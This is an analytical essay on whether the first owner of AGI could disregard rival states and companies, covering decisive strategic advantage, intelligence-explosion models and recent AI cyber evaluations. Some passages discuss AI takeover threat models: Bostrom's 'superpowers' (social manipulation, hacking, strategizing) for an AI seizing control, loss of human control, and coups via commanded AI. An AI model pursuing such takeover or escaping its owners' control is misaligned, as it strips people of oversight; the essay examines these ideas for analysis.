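# Would Controlling AGI Let Its Owner Ignore Rivals? Competition and Winner-Take-All Dynamics in AI Development

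## What would it mean for rivals not to matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Companies and governments, mainly in the United States and China, are competing to lead in the technology that might produce it. Some people argue that whoever first controls AGI could disregard every competitor, because nothing the others did would change the outcome. President Donald Trump gave a short version of this view on 13 September 2026, when he was asked whether the industry should slow down. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

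Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give "those who have it" "complete dominance over those who don't". By superintelligence he means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to do decades of military research in a few years, and robot factories to build what they design. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as large an advantage and would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively.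 In a very fast transition, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls this view the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI takes over the work of AI research. From then on the best available AI sets the pace of progress, so any gap between the leader and the rest widens until nobody can close it. The leader uses the same systems for weapons research until it can disable every adversary's defences with little harm to itself. It then stops all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and keeps its lead.

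### The terms

Whether an owner of AGI could ignore rivals depends a good deal on the difference between AGI and superintelligence. A machine that matches capable people could replace a workforce, but it is much less clear that it could find every submarine in the ocean. People who think the owner could ignore rivals usually expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research.

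Neither "superintelligence" nor "AGI" has a precise definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, writes of intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very general domains. Wilks (2019), a critic, points out that Bostrom concedes the vagueness, and that the definition needs "many domains" because computers beat people at arithmetic and chess long ago. Some experts use a much stricter definition, AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observes that researchers have no universally agreed definition of AGI, so its arrival may be a gradual realisation with no particular date. That would make it hard to say who reached AGI first.

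The leader is the company, state or bloc with the most capable AI, and the follower is the one next behind. A lead is the gap between them, measured in time or in capability. The same lead in time can mean different leads in capability, because six months may separate two nearly identical systems when progress is slow and two very different ones when it is fast. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that "AI" is too broad a thing to lead in. One country might have the best model on hard mathematics while another uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. For Bauschard, the lead that matters is a material difference in what one side can do to the other.

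In 2014, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient to enable an actor "to achieve complete world domination". Whether a lead amounts to a DSA depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The standard is also high. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis on the American case for racing, Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" falls short of it, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq is an imperfect example, since the 2003 invasion did remove the government, though it did not give the United States lasting control of what followed. Compared with the Gulf War, these wars show how much harder it is to impose one's will on a country than to destroy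 its army.

The holder of a DSA might choose not to use it, but using it could produce a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The term does not imply that such an order is good or bad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine.

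Two more terms describe the stakes, and neither implies conquest. The winner's advantage is how much better off the first laboratory to build AGI is than the second. It is small if the second can sell an equivalent system a month later. In the extreme case, called winner-take-all, the first laboratory gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. Economists and game theorists build race models around the winner's advantage. RAND, a research organisation, has also described a decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer catch up.

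### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

People who say that rivals would not matter may mean any of three things:

- **During the race.** The leader can choose its speed, its spending and its safety precautions as if it were alone.
- **Once AGI exists.** From that moment the owner can do what it wants, and no rival can prevent it or make it pay a serious price.
- **In the long run.** Rivals may cause trouble for years, but the order that finally settles over the world is the owner's, and nothing they did alters it.

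The first can be false while the third is true. Suppose a follower is four months behind and keeps trying to steal the leader's models. The leader spends heavily on security, cuts its testing short and launches earlier than it wanted. It still finishes first, gains a DSA and bars everyone else from building advanced AI. The follower's actions affected the leader throughout the race but have no remaining effect a century later.

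Almost nobody with a worked-out position holds the first reading, even among those most convinced that superintelligence would be decisive. Aschenbrenner expects China to be a formidable competitor that could outbuild the United States in electricity and computing and, given the poor security of American laboratories in 2024, steal the rest of what it needs. With a copy of an automated AI researcher and less caution, it could reach superintelligence first. If the winner takes everything, the follower matters greatly to the leader until the race is over, partly because it determines how carefully the leader can proceed. In Aschenbrenner's account, a two-year lead leaves room to pause for safety work in the middle of an intelligence explosion, while a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all".

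Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons similarly from a different starting point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on risk can keep up. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. As Bauschard reports the argument, developers in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows, because those projects, once ahead, would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Amodei does not say in this passage that a lead would make rivals irrelevant for good. In an earlier essay, which Mateusz quotes, he wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority"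 and then offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy.

Bostrom's work supports the third reading, with qualifications. Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, and that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. But that forecast covers every route to one, including treaties and a gradual convergence of values, so it doesn't measure the chance that the first owner of AGI will rule.

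The second reading can also hold without the third. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States alone had atomic bombs, and it did not turn the monopoly into a permanent order. Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed whether it could have (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). One proposed that bombing Soviet cities early, and replenishing the stock of bombs quickly, would have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world in this way, a small group inside it could hardly have done so. Similarly, a company that owns AGI is still subject to a government, whose decisions would also have to stop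 mattering.

### The chain of conditions

For the owner of AGI to be able to ignore rivals in the second or third sense, six things have to be true together.

1. **The AI is capable enough.** It has to do the particular things that would defeat or outgrow a rival. Passing some agreed test for AGI is not sufficient.
2. **The lead is large enough.** If the follower reaches the same capability before the leader has made use of it, there are two owners.
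3. **The lead does not leak.** Theft, publication, departing staff or imitation could hand the follower what the leader has.
4. **Capability converts into power.** Designs have to become weapons, factories or income. Bauschard lists what AI-driven drones require besides a good model: minerals, components, energy, engineers, supply chains and military units to use them.
5. **Rivals do not stop it in time.** They can see the lead coming, and they have sabotage, alliances and existing weapons to respond with.
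6. **The owner really controls the system.** Otherwise the AI, or whoever has secretly gained command of it, decides what happens.

If any one of these conditions fails, the rivals, or somebody else, matter again. Failure of the sixth, control of the AI, would not save the competitors. Amadori and colleagues place this condition at the centre of the dispute between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents largely agree about the pace and power of AI but expect humanity to lose control of it. People can also cause control to fail, as in the "snap coups" described in the same survey, in which the person or faction that commands the AI overthrows the government that was supposed to own it. Adherents of a third view, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without ever giving one state the means to prevail over all others, so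 they expect the first or fourth condition to fail.

A chain of likely conditions can be unlikely as a whole. The probability that all six hold is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

where each p is the probability of that condition given that the ones before it hold. Purely for illustration, put every p at 0.8. The product is about 0.26. At 0.9 it is about 0.53, so that someone who is quite confident of every single step should still regard the conclusion as little better than a coin toss. These figures are nobody's estimates.

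The six conditions are correlated, so it would be a mistake to estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. A fast intelligence explosion, for example, would make the AI more capable, widen the lead and give rivals less time to react. If each condition has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all six hold can be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, depending on whether they tend to fail in different circumstances or in the same ones. Some conditions also work against others. More capable systems may be harder to control. A leader that sells access to its model to earn money also lets competitors train on the model's outputs (distillation). Bauschard warns that an overwhelming lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the attack that condition five rules out. Some failures may matter less, since a stolen model does less harm if the thief lacks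 the chips to run it at scale. Multiplying the probabilities shows why a series of plausible steps is not a proof, but it cannot settle how likely the conclusion is.

Even if the chain of reasoning is sound, it doesn't settle whether anyone should race. Mateusz separates four theses that advocates often treat as one: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage (DSA); that it would be good for the United States to have one; that the United States can get one under present conditions, and soon enough to make the effort worthwhile; and that trying is its best option even after its rivals respond. Someone could accept the first three and reject the fourth because the rivals' response might leave both sides worse off.

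### The "no finish line" objection

Some critics reject the picture of a race altogether. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson make the fullest case in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They argue that competition in AI is an accumulation of capabilities with no fixed endpoint like the Moon landing in the space race. Weapons have always spread to other states able to build them, and software spreads faster. A leader that speeds up often helps its competitors speed up too, by showing what is possible. Arbel and Tokson also don't expect lasting economic dominance, because AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first successful firm. They conclude that an American lead is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other competitive industry.

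Scott reaches a similar view by comparing AI with spaceflight. Reaching orbit and landing on the Moon gave the public a sense of closure, but AI develops continuously, "without a definitive endpoint", and the advantage of moving first may be fleeting. Scott traces the language of winning to "Western notions of winner-takes-all capitalism". That may be where the metaphor comes from, but its origin does not determine whether a decisive lead is possible.

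Bauschard is less dismissive and agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard calls Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "an incomplete link chain" because Amodei goes from a lead to military domination without saying which capabilities are involved, how large the lead would be or how long it would last. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. This objection is weaker. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control and that they could dominate militarily "even if they avoid those risks", so Amodei treats control as a separate condition.

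People disagree partly about what it means to win. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks the race can be won and describes two ways to win it. One is to reach superintelligence first. The other is to own the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. Leavy puts China ahead in the second, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. But a country that wins this way has influence because others keep choosing its model, and they could choose another.

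The two sides disagree less about the first kind of victory than their titles suggest. Arbel and Tokson allow one exception to their thesis, which is that a state could win a lasting victory if it used its advantage "to permanently disable the competitor", by conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research, or making a threat grave enough to force permanent submission. This is close to what Bostrom means by using a DSA. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make this possible, and wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms and a non-proliferation regime on everyone else. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and they call a pre-emptive attack on a peaceful competitor a moral abomination. They accept that self-improving AI could give a durable advantage if its returns were exponential, but they think this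 unlikely given the limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. Their objection to superintelligence is different. They grant that its strategic benefits are "potentially enormous", but argue that building it before anyone can reliably align it, that is, make it act as its developers or users intend, would be a race "toward a brick wall".

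## What would AGI have to be able to do?

Aschenbrenner and critics such as Arbel and Tokson disagree partly about what the winner of the race would own. A company whose AI can do the work of a million office workers has different options from a state whose AI also runs mines and missile plants, yet people call both systems AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the usual case for racing as the claim that automated labour would speed up economic and technological progress, which would then lead to military superiority. Each step in that argument requires the AI to do more than the previous step.

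### Three levels of capability

The lowest level is human-level AGI, running in as many copies as its owner's chips can support. A million copies working around the clock at a person's pace would do as much in a week as 4.2 million people with 40-hour jobs, and at ten times that pace they would do as much as 42 million. A follower with weaker AI and an ordinary workforce could not stop the owner from writing software, searching for security holes or drafting weapons designs on that scale. But the follower could ban the owner's products, and it would keep its factories, army and nuclear weapons. The copies would also have to wait for clinical trials, wind-tunnel tests and steel deliveries.

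Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, expects AI to gain influence through automated firms that outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", not through a single AI that outthinks the world. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick's talent gave him no power, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

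The next level is AI that is superhuman at research. Its owner could find things that a follower's human-level systems would not find in time, such as a flaw in widely used software, a new kind of sensor or a better way to train AI. A better training method would be especially valuable because it could speed up later research. The follower could not prevent such a discovery and might not learn of it for months. But it could copy the result once it saw it, or steal the design, and it would have some time to do so while the owner turned designs into equipment. That delay is shortest for cyber weapons, which need no factory.

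The highest level is superintelligence that also controls robots and factories. Its owner can build what the AI designs, including more factories. A follower whose AI is superhuman only at research might understand all of these designs but be unable to produce them as quickly. Stealing the model would help the follower less, because it would still lack the machines. Its remaining options would be to attack before the factories were ready or to rely on the nuclear weapons it already had.

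Real systems improve in much smaller steps than these, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base an objection on this. They write that advocates of racing seem to imagine a capability level at which AI gives a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over anyone whose AI is one level lower. They doubt that any single step does this. A DSA may instead require a large gap, such as AI at level 30 when competitors are at level 15. If so, a leader could reach every level first but never gain a DSA, because it was never more than one level ahead. They concede that an intelligence explosion might open a large gap quickly.

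### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six abilities, which he calls superpowers, that would matter most to an AI taking control of the world. Intelligence amplification is the AI's ability to make itself more intelligent. Strategizing is planning for distant goals and overcoming opposition. Social manipulation is getting people to serve its goals, and hacking is finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. Technology research would supply weapons and surveillance systems, and economic productivity would supply money to buy influence and hardware.

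An AI does not need to start with all six. *Superintelligence 8*, the online reading group's notes on this chapter, gives the example of an AI with strong research skills that builds its own social skills. Intelligence amplification is the most important item on the list because a system that has it may be able to acquire the others.

Bostrom is writing about an AI that pursues its own goals. A company or government would have these powers only as long as it controlled the system. The list covers only cognitive abilities, so it leaves out robots, mines and factories. Bostrom expects an AI with these abilities to obtain physical resources by buying them, persuading people to provide them or taking over existing machines. His critics think obtaining those resources is the hard part.

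### The case that power depends on deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but dispute that capability turns into power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power, because they have better knowledge, tools and organisations.

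Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption, and they argue that different factors limit the speed of each. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, workflows and hiring before they could benefit from electricity. Tests can also overstate how well a product will work in practice. A sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in validation came partly from cases that doctors had already recognized.

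They also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because these tasks involve a lot of irreducible chance and skilled people are already near the limit. If these predictions are right, an AI would have little advantage in social manipulation and less than Bostrom supposes in strategizing, both of which are on his list.

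The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It suggests that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits, whom "superforecasters" and then teams of superforecasters later surpassed. It also thinks the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive institutions, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but one survey found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The AI Futures Project also argues that the only adopters who matter much in its scenario are governments, armed forces and AI laboratories, which can use their own models the day training finishes.

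Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to affect the world only as products were developed and adopted, even if methods improved arbitrarily fast inside a laboratory. The AI Futures Project responds that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to remove obstacles to development and adoption, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. But that takes exceptional powers of persuasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to have, so the reply will convince only people who already disagree with them.

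Patel has a different reason for doubting that intelligence brings power. He thinks political power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people work together, and presidents have it because millions of people consider their governments legitimate. A reader of his essay objected that one AI might combine talents that humans divide among themselves, such as a physicist's knowledge and a politician's feel for people, and might run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a good reply to the observation that physicists do not run the world, but it doesn't explain how the copies would acquire legitimacy.

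Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow deployment is good evidence against a sudden economic victory but provides little evidence about a military one. An owner that wants to earn most of the world's income needs customers, who take time to reorganise their work, whereas breaking into a rival's networks requires no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they also distinguish their argument about the labour market, which rests on slow diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which rests on society's ability to build up its defences.

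In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists. They disagree about whether and when it will exist, and about what would follow.

### What the common objections assume

Four common objections to the idea that AGI would make rivals irrelevant also depend on assumptions about what AGI can do.

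| Objection | What it assumes about AGI | If AGI is weaker than assumed | If AGI is stronger than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals catch up | Each system is somewhat better than the last, and being a step ahead does not let the leader stop the follower | The objection gets stronger: the follower has less to match | It fails if AI research speeds up until a few months are worth many steps, or if the leader can disable the follower's programme |
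| Secrets leak | AI cannot protect its owner's computers from a determined state, and the thief can run what it steals | Leaks continue, but a stolen model is worth less | It weakens if AI secures the owner's systems, or if the advantage is in factories; it gets stronger if AI helps thieves more than defenders |
| Factories take years | AI designs things, but people and existing machines build them | It holds, and design work is slow too | It weakens if AI-run robots can build factories and more robots, though mining, shipping and testing still take time |
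| Nuclear weapons protect the weak | AI cannot find, disable or intercept nearly all of a rival's weapons | It holds | It fails only if AI can do this reliably enough for the owner to risk an attack |

An AGI that overcomes one of these objections may not overcome the others. A superhuman hacker might protect its owner's secrets without making concrete set any faster. An AI that runs an enormous robot industry might still be unable to find a submarine. Anyone who answers all four objections with "but AGI could do that" is assuming several different abilities, and each needs its own argument.

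The objection that rivals catch up is the easiest to check against experience, at least for models that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best systems by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests. The institute later measured a smaller lag in cyber skills, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the best systems' more recent jumps in ability. A lag of several months could give the leader enough time if it needs only a week on a rival's network, but not if it needs years to build factories.

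More capability can also leave the owner worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, the main hope of gaining a large lead over rivals, also raises the risk of losing control, because development would be faster and less careful. A machine capable enough to overcome every objection in the table might be one that nobody can control.

### Winning by definition

One could also define AGI so that its owner cannot lose. If a sceptic asks how the owner would overcome a nuclear power, the reply is that a system unable to do so would not be true AGI. The claim that AGI's owner can defeat all rivals is then true by definition and no longer a prediction. It gives no reason to expect that anyone will build such a system, or that the first company whose AI matches human workers will have done so.

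Patel describes once defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids equating the two. But then the link between intelligence and power needs evidence, and among humans it looks weak.

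Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to the same difficulty. They treat any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a plausible target of a race, and they do not count someone who expects AI to fall short of that as an advocate of "AGI racing". But they avoid the difficulty because they define AGI by its cognitive proficiency, so whether AGI gives a DSA is a separate assumption, which they go on to dispute.

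Sceptics can also make their view true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. If everything an AI does for its owner counts as human ability, no achievement could show that AI had surpassed people. In reply, the AI Futures Project cites *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017), a satirical paper that uses the same style of argument to conclude that no machine can be larger than a human, since a person standing on a train would count as larger than the train. Even under the sceptics' definition, a government could still act with the help of far better AI than anyone else has, which is what people worry about when they ask whether an owner of AGI could ignore its rivals.

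Some people instead define AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that automating a task makes it cheap and that people then move on to other work, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing and "the goalpost of AGI will continually move further away". By that definition, there might never be an owner of AGI, even if one country's AI had overwhelmed all the others.

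The solution is to describe an ability without mentioning victory, and then ask whether it would be enough to win. Bauschard suggests asking whether a claimed advantage works reliably outside a benchmark, whether it is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it will last beyond the next model release. One of Bauschard's examples is a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems can neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. This is a specific gap, and evidence could show whether it exists.

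### Where present systems stand

The best recent evidence on such a gap comes from hacking. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a way in for attackers. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login to the company's systems, and had to recover the encoded password of the research domain's administrator without human help.

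*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had completed a much easier range in 3 of 10 attempts.

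At the median price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 such runs. This is already something like the lowest of the three levels, skilled work in many cheap copies, though only in one field. The result also bears on whether a single step can matter, because one generation of models separated complete failure from complete success. That doesn't refute Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, since a model's skill can rise gradually and still cross the threshold of a particular test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a less abrupt change in tests on real software and hardware. Success on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra, and neither model solved any "Elite" challenge.

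Zero Energy also does not show that a rival state would be unable to defend itself. It tested whether a model could break into a small, well-built network with automated protection but no human or AI defenders, and a follower one level behind would presumably have its own AI defending its networks. Zorz lists other caveats from AISI. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

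AI systems have also solved major open problems in mathematics during 2026. This puts them close to superhuman research in a subject that needs no laboratory and where a computer can check the results. Research that depends on experiments is a harder test, because experiments take time to run, however capable the AI is.

Ordinary business has changed much more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has grown since, and such figures go out of date quickly, as the AI Futures Project points out. Even so, in May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson reported that employment and wages were rising among radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that there was no job from 2022 that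 AI could yet do from beginning to end.

Robots are even further from what the strongest version of the claim requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite comparatively slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon allow the rapid manufacture of weapons. The AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence within about a decade, agrees that building robots and refitting factories will be harder than adopting AI in offices, but thinks AI can help overcome the obstacles. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently would need far less testing. Many jobs that involve driving also include other physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy, who studied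 truck drivers and found that besides driving, they inspect and repair their vehicles, secure and guard the freight, deal with customers and sometimes unload the goods. Levy expects machines to take over much of that work only long after they can drive on motorways.

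## Can a lead of months become decisive?

Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in AI because he assumes that AI will by then do years' worth of research in those months. In most industries such a lead matters much less. A carmaker that releases a new engine six months before its competitor, for example, can expect little more than some extra sales.

### Leads in time and leads in capability

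Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, and suppose the follower goes through the same stages a fixed time L later. The gap in capability between them is

C(t) − C(t − L).

A convenient unit for C is a year of ordinary progress, the amount the field made in a year before AI began to speed it up. A six-month lead amounts to half a year of progress at the ordinary pace, but five years at ten times that pace. The table shows a leader that speeds up tenfold at month 0 and reaches a plateau at month 12, and a follower that does the same six months later.

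| Month | Leader's progress since month 0 | Follower's position on the same scale | Gap, in years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gap grows only while the leader is moving faster than it was six months earlier. Once both are moving at the higher speed, the gap stays at five years, and when the leader stops, the follower catches up within six months. The leader might stop because it has run out of better algorithms or chips, or because it wants time for safety work. In this example, it is at least two and a half years ahead for about twelve months. An attack on computer networks might easily fit into those twelve calendar months, but a new generation of submarines would take longer.

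The formula also assumes that the follower's curve is a copy of the leader's, but it may not be. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Revenue is not capability, but a company that starts behind can clearly be on a steeper curve, and then the leader's lead in time shrinks until the follower overtakes it.

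### How an intelligence explosion would work

The usual reason for expecting a speed-up close to tenfold is the intelligence explosion, which would begin when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. The leader would set many copies to work on software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much capability it gets from its chips. When the copies find a more efficient method, the same chips could run more copies, or better ones, which would then look for the next improvement. This cycle could repeat without new chip factories.

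But each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the balance between these two effects as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is greater than one, progress accelerates.

To see why, suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that the research workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. Write S for efficiency and R for cumulative effort. Then S is proportional to R^r, and R grows at a rate proportional to S. It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

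- If r is 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- If r is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months.

With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. No real system could do that, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do.

Eth and Davidson conclude from past gains in software efficiency that r could well be above one. In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how far the process would go. Their answer depends on the initial speed-up from automating research, r, and how far software is from its limits, all of which they have to guess. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one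 year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. By their estimates, the tenfold speed in the table is possible but unlikely. At three times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead would equal a year and a half of ordinary progress.

### Chips and diminishing returns

AIs that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. If waiting for experiments takes half of a research project's time, even infinitely fast thinkers could only double its speed. This objection applies especially to an explosion in software alone, because that scenario adds researchers without adding chips.

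Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and stop failing runs early. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. These methods help less with ideas that researchers can only judge at the scale of the largest models.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a fixed coding agent to run the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks are a small sample, but if the result carries over to work inside the laboratories, a shortage of chips would slow AI models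 doing research less than it slows human researchers.

Training also slows the leader down, because a large model can take months to train. A leader that is six months ahead may complete only a few generations of models before the follower begins the same process. Better methods can shorten training, and some improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

Diminishing returns are harder to assess. The historical data come from years in which companies added both researchers and chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers. Also, r might start above one but fall below it before the gap was large enough to matter. Progress would then slow and the follower would begin to catch up, as in the last rows of the table.

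### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if progress were gradual and spread over many projects. He started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the transition to advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

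Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He thought the Germany of 1939, for example, would have defeated the whole world of 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should give the same advantage, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that length. The leader could use everything that others published and add the discoveries it kept secret, so it would know more than anyone else even if it made fewer discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way at 30 per cent or more.

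Readers disputed the historical comparison. One objected that the Germany of 1939 relied on fuel and other supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Another noted that the 30-year figure was based on great powers, whereas an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double in size some 17 times to equal it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and population, and ruled it three years later. The leading AI companies are now much larger than the project in the objection.

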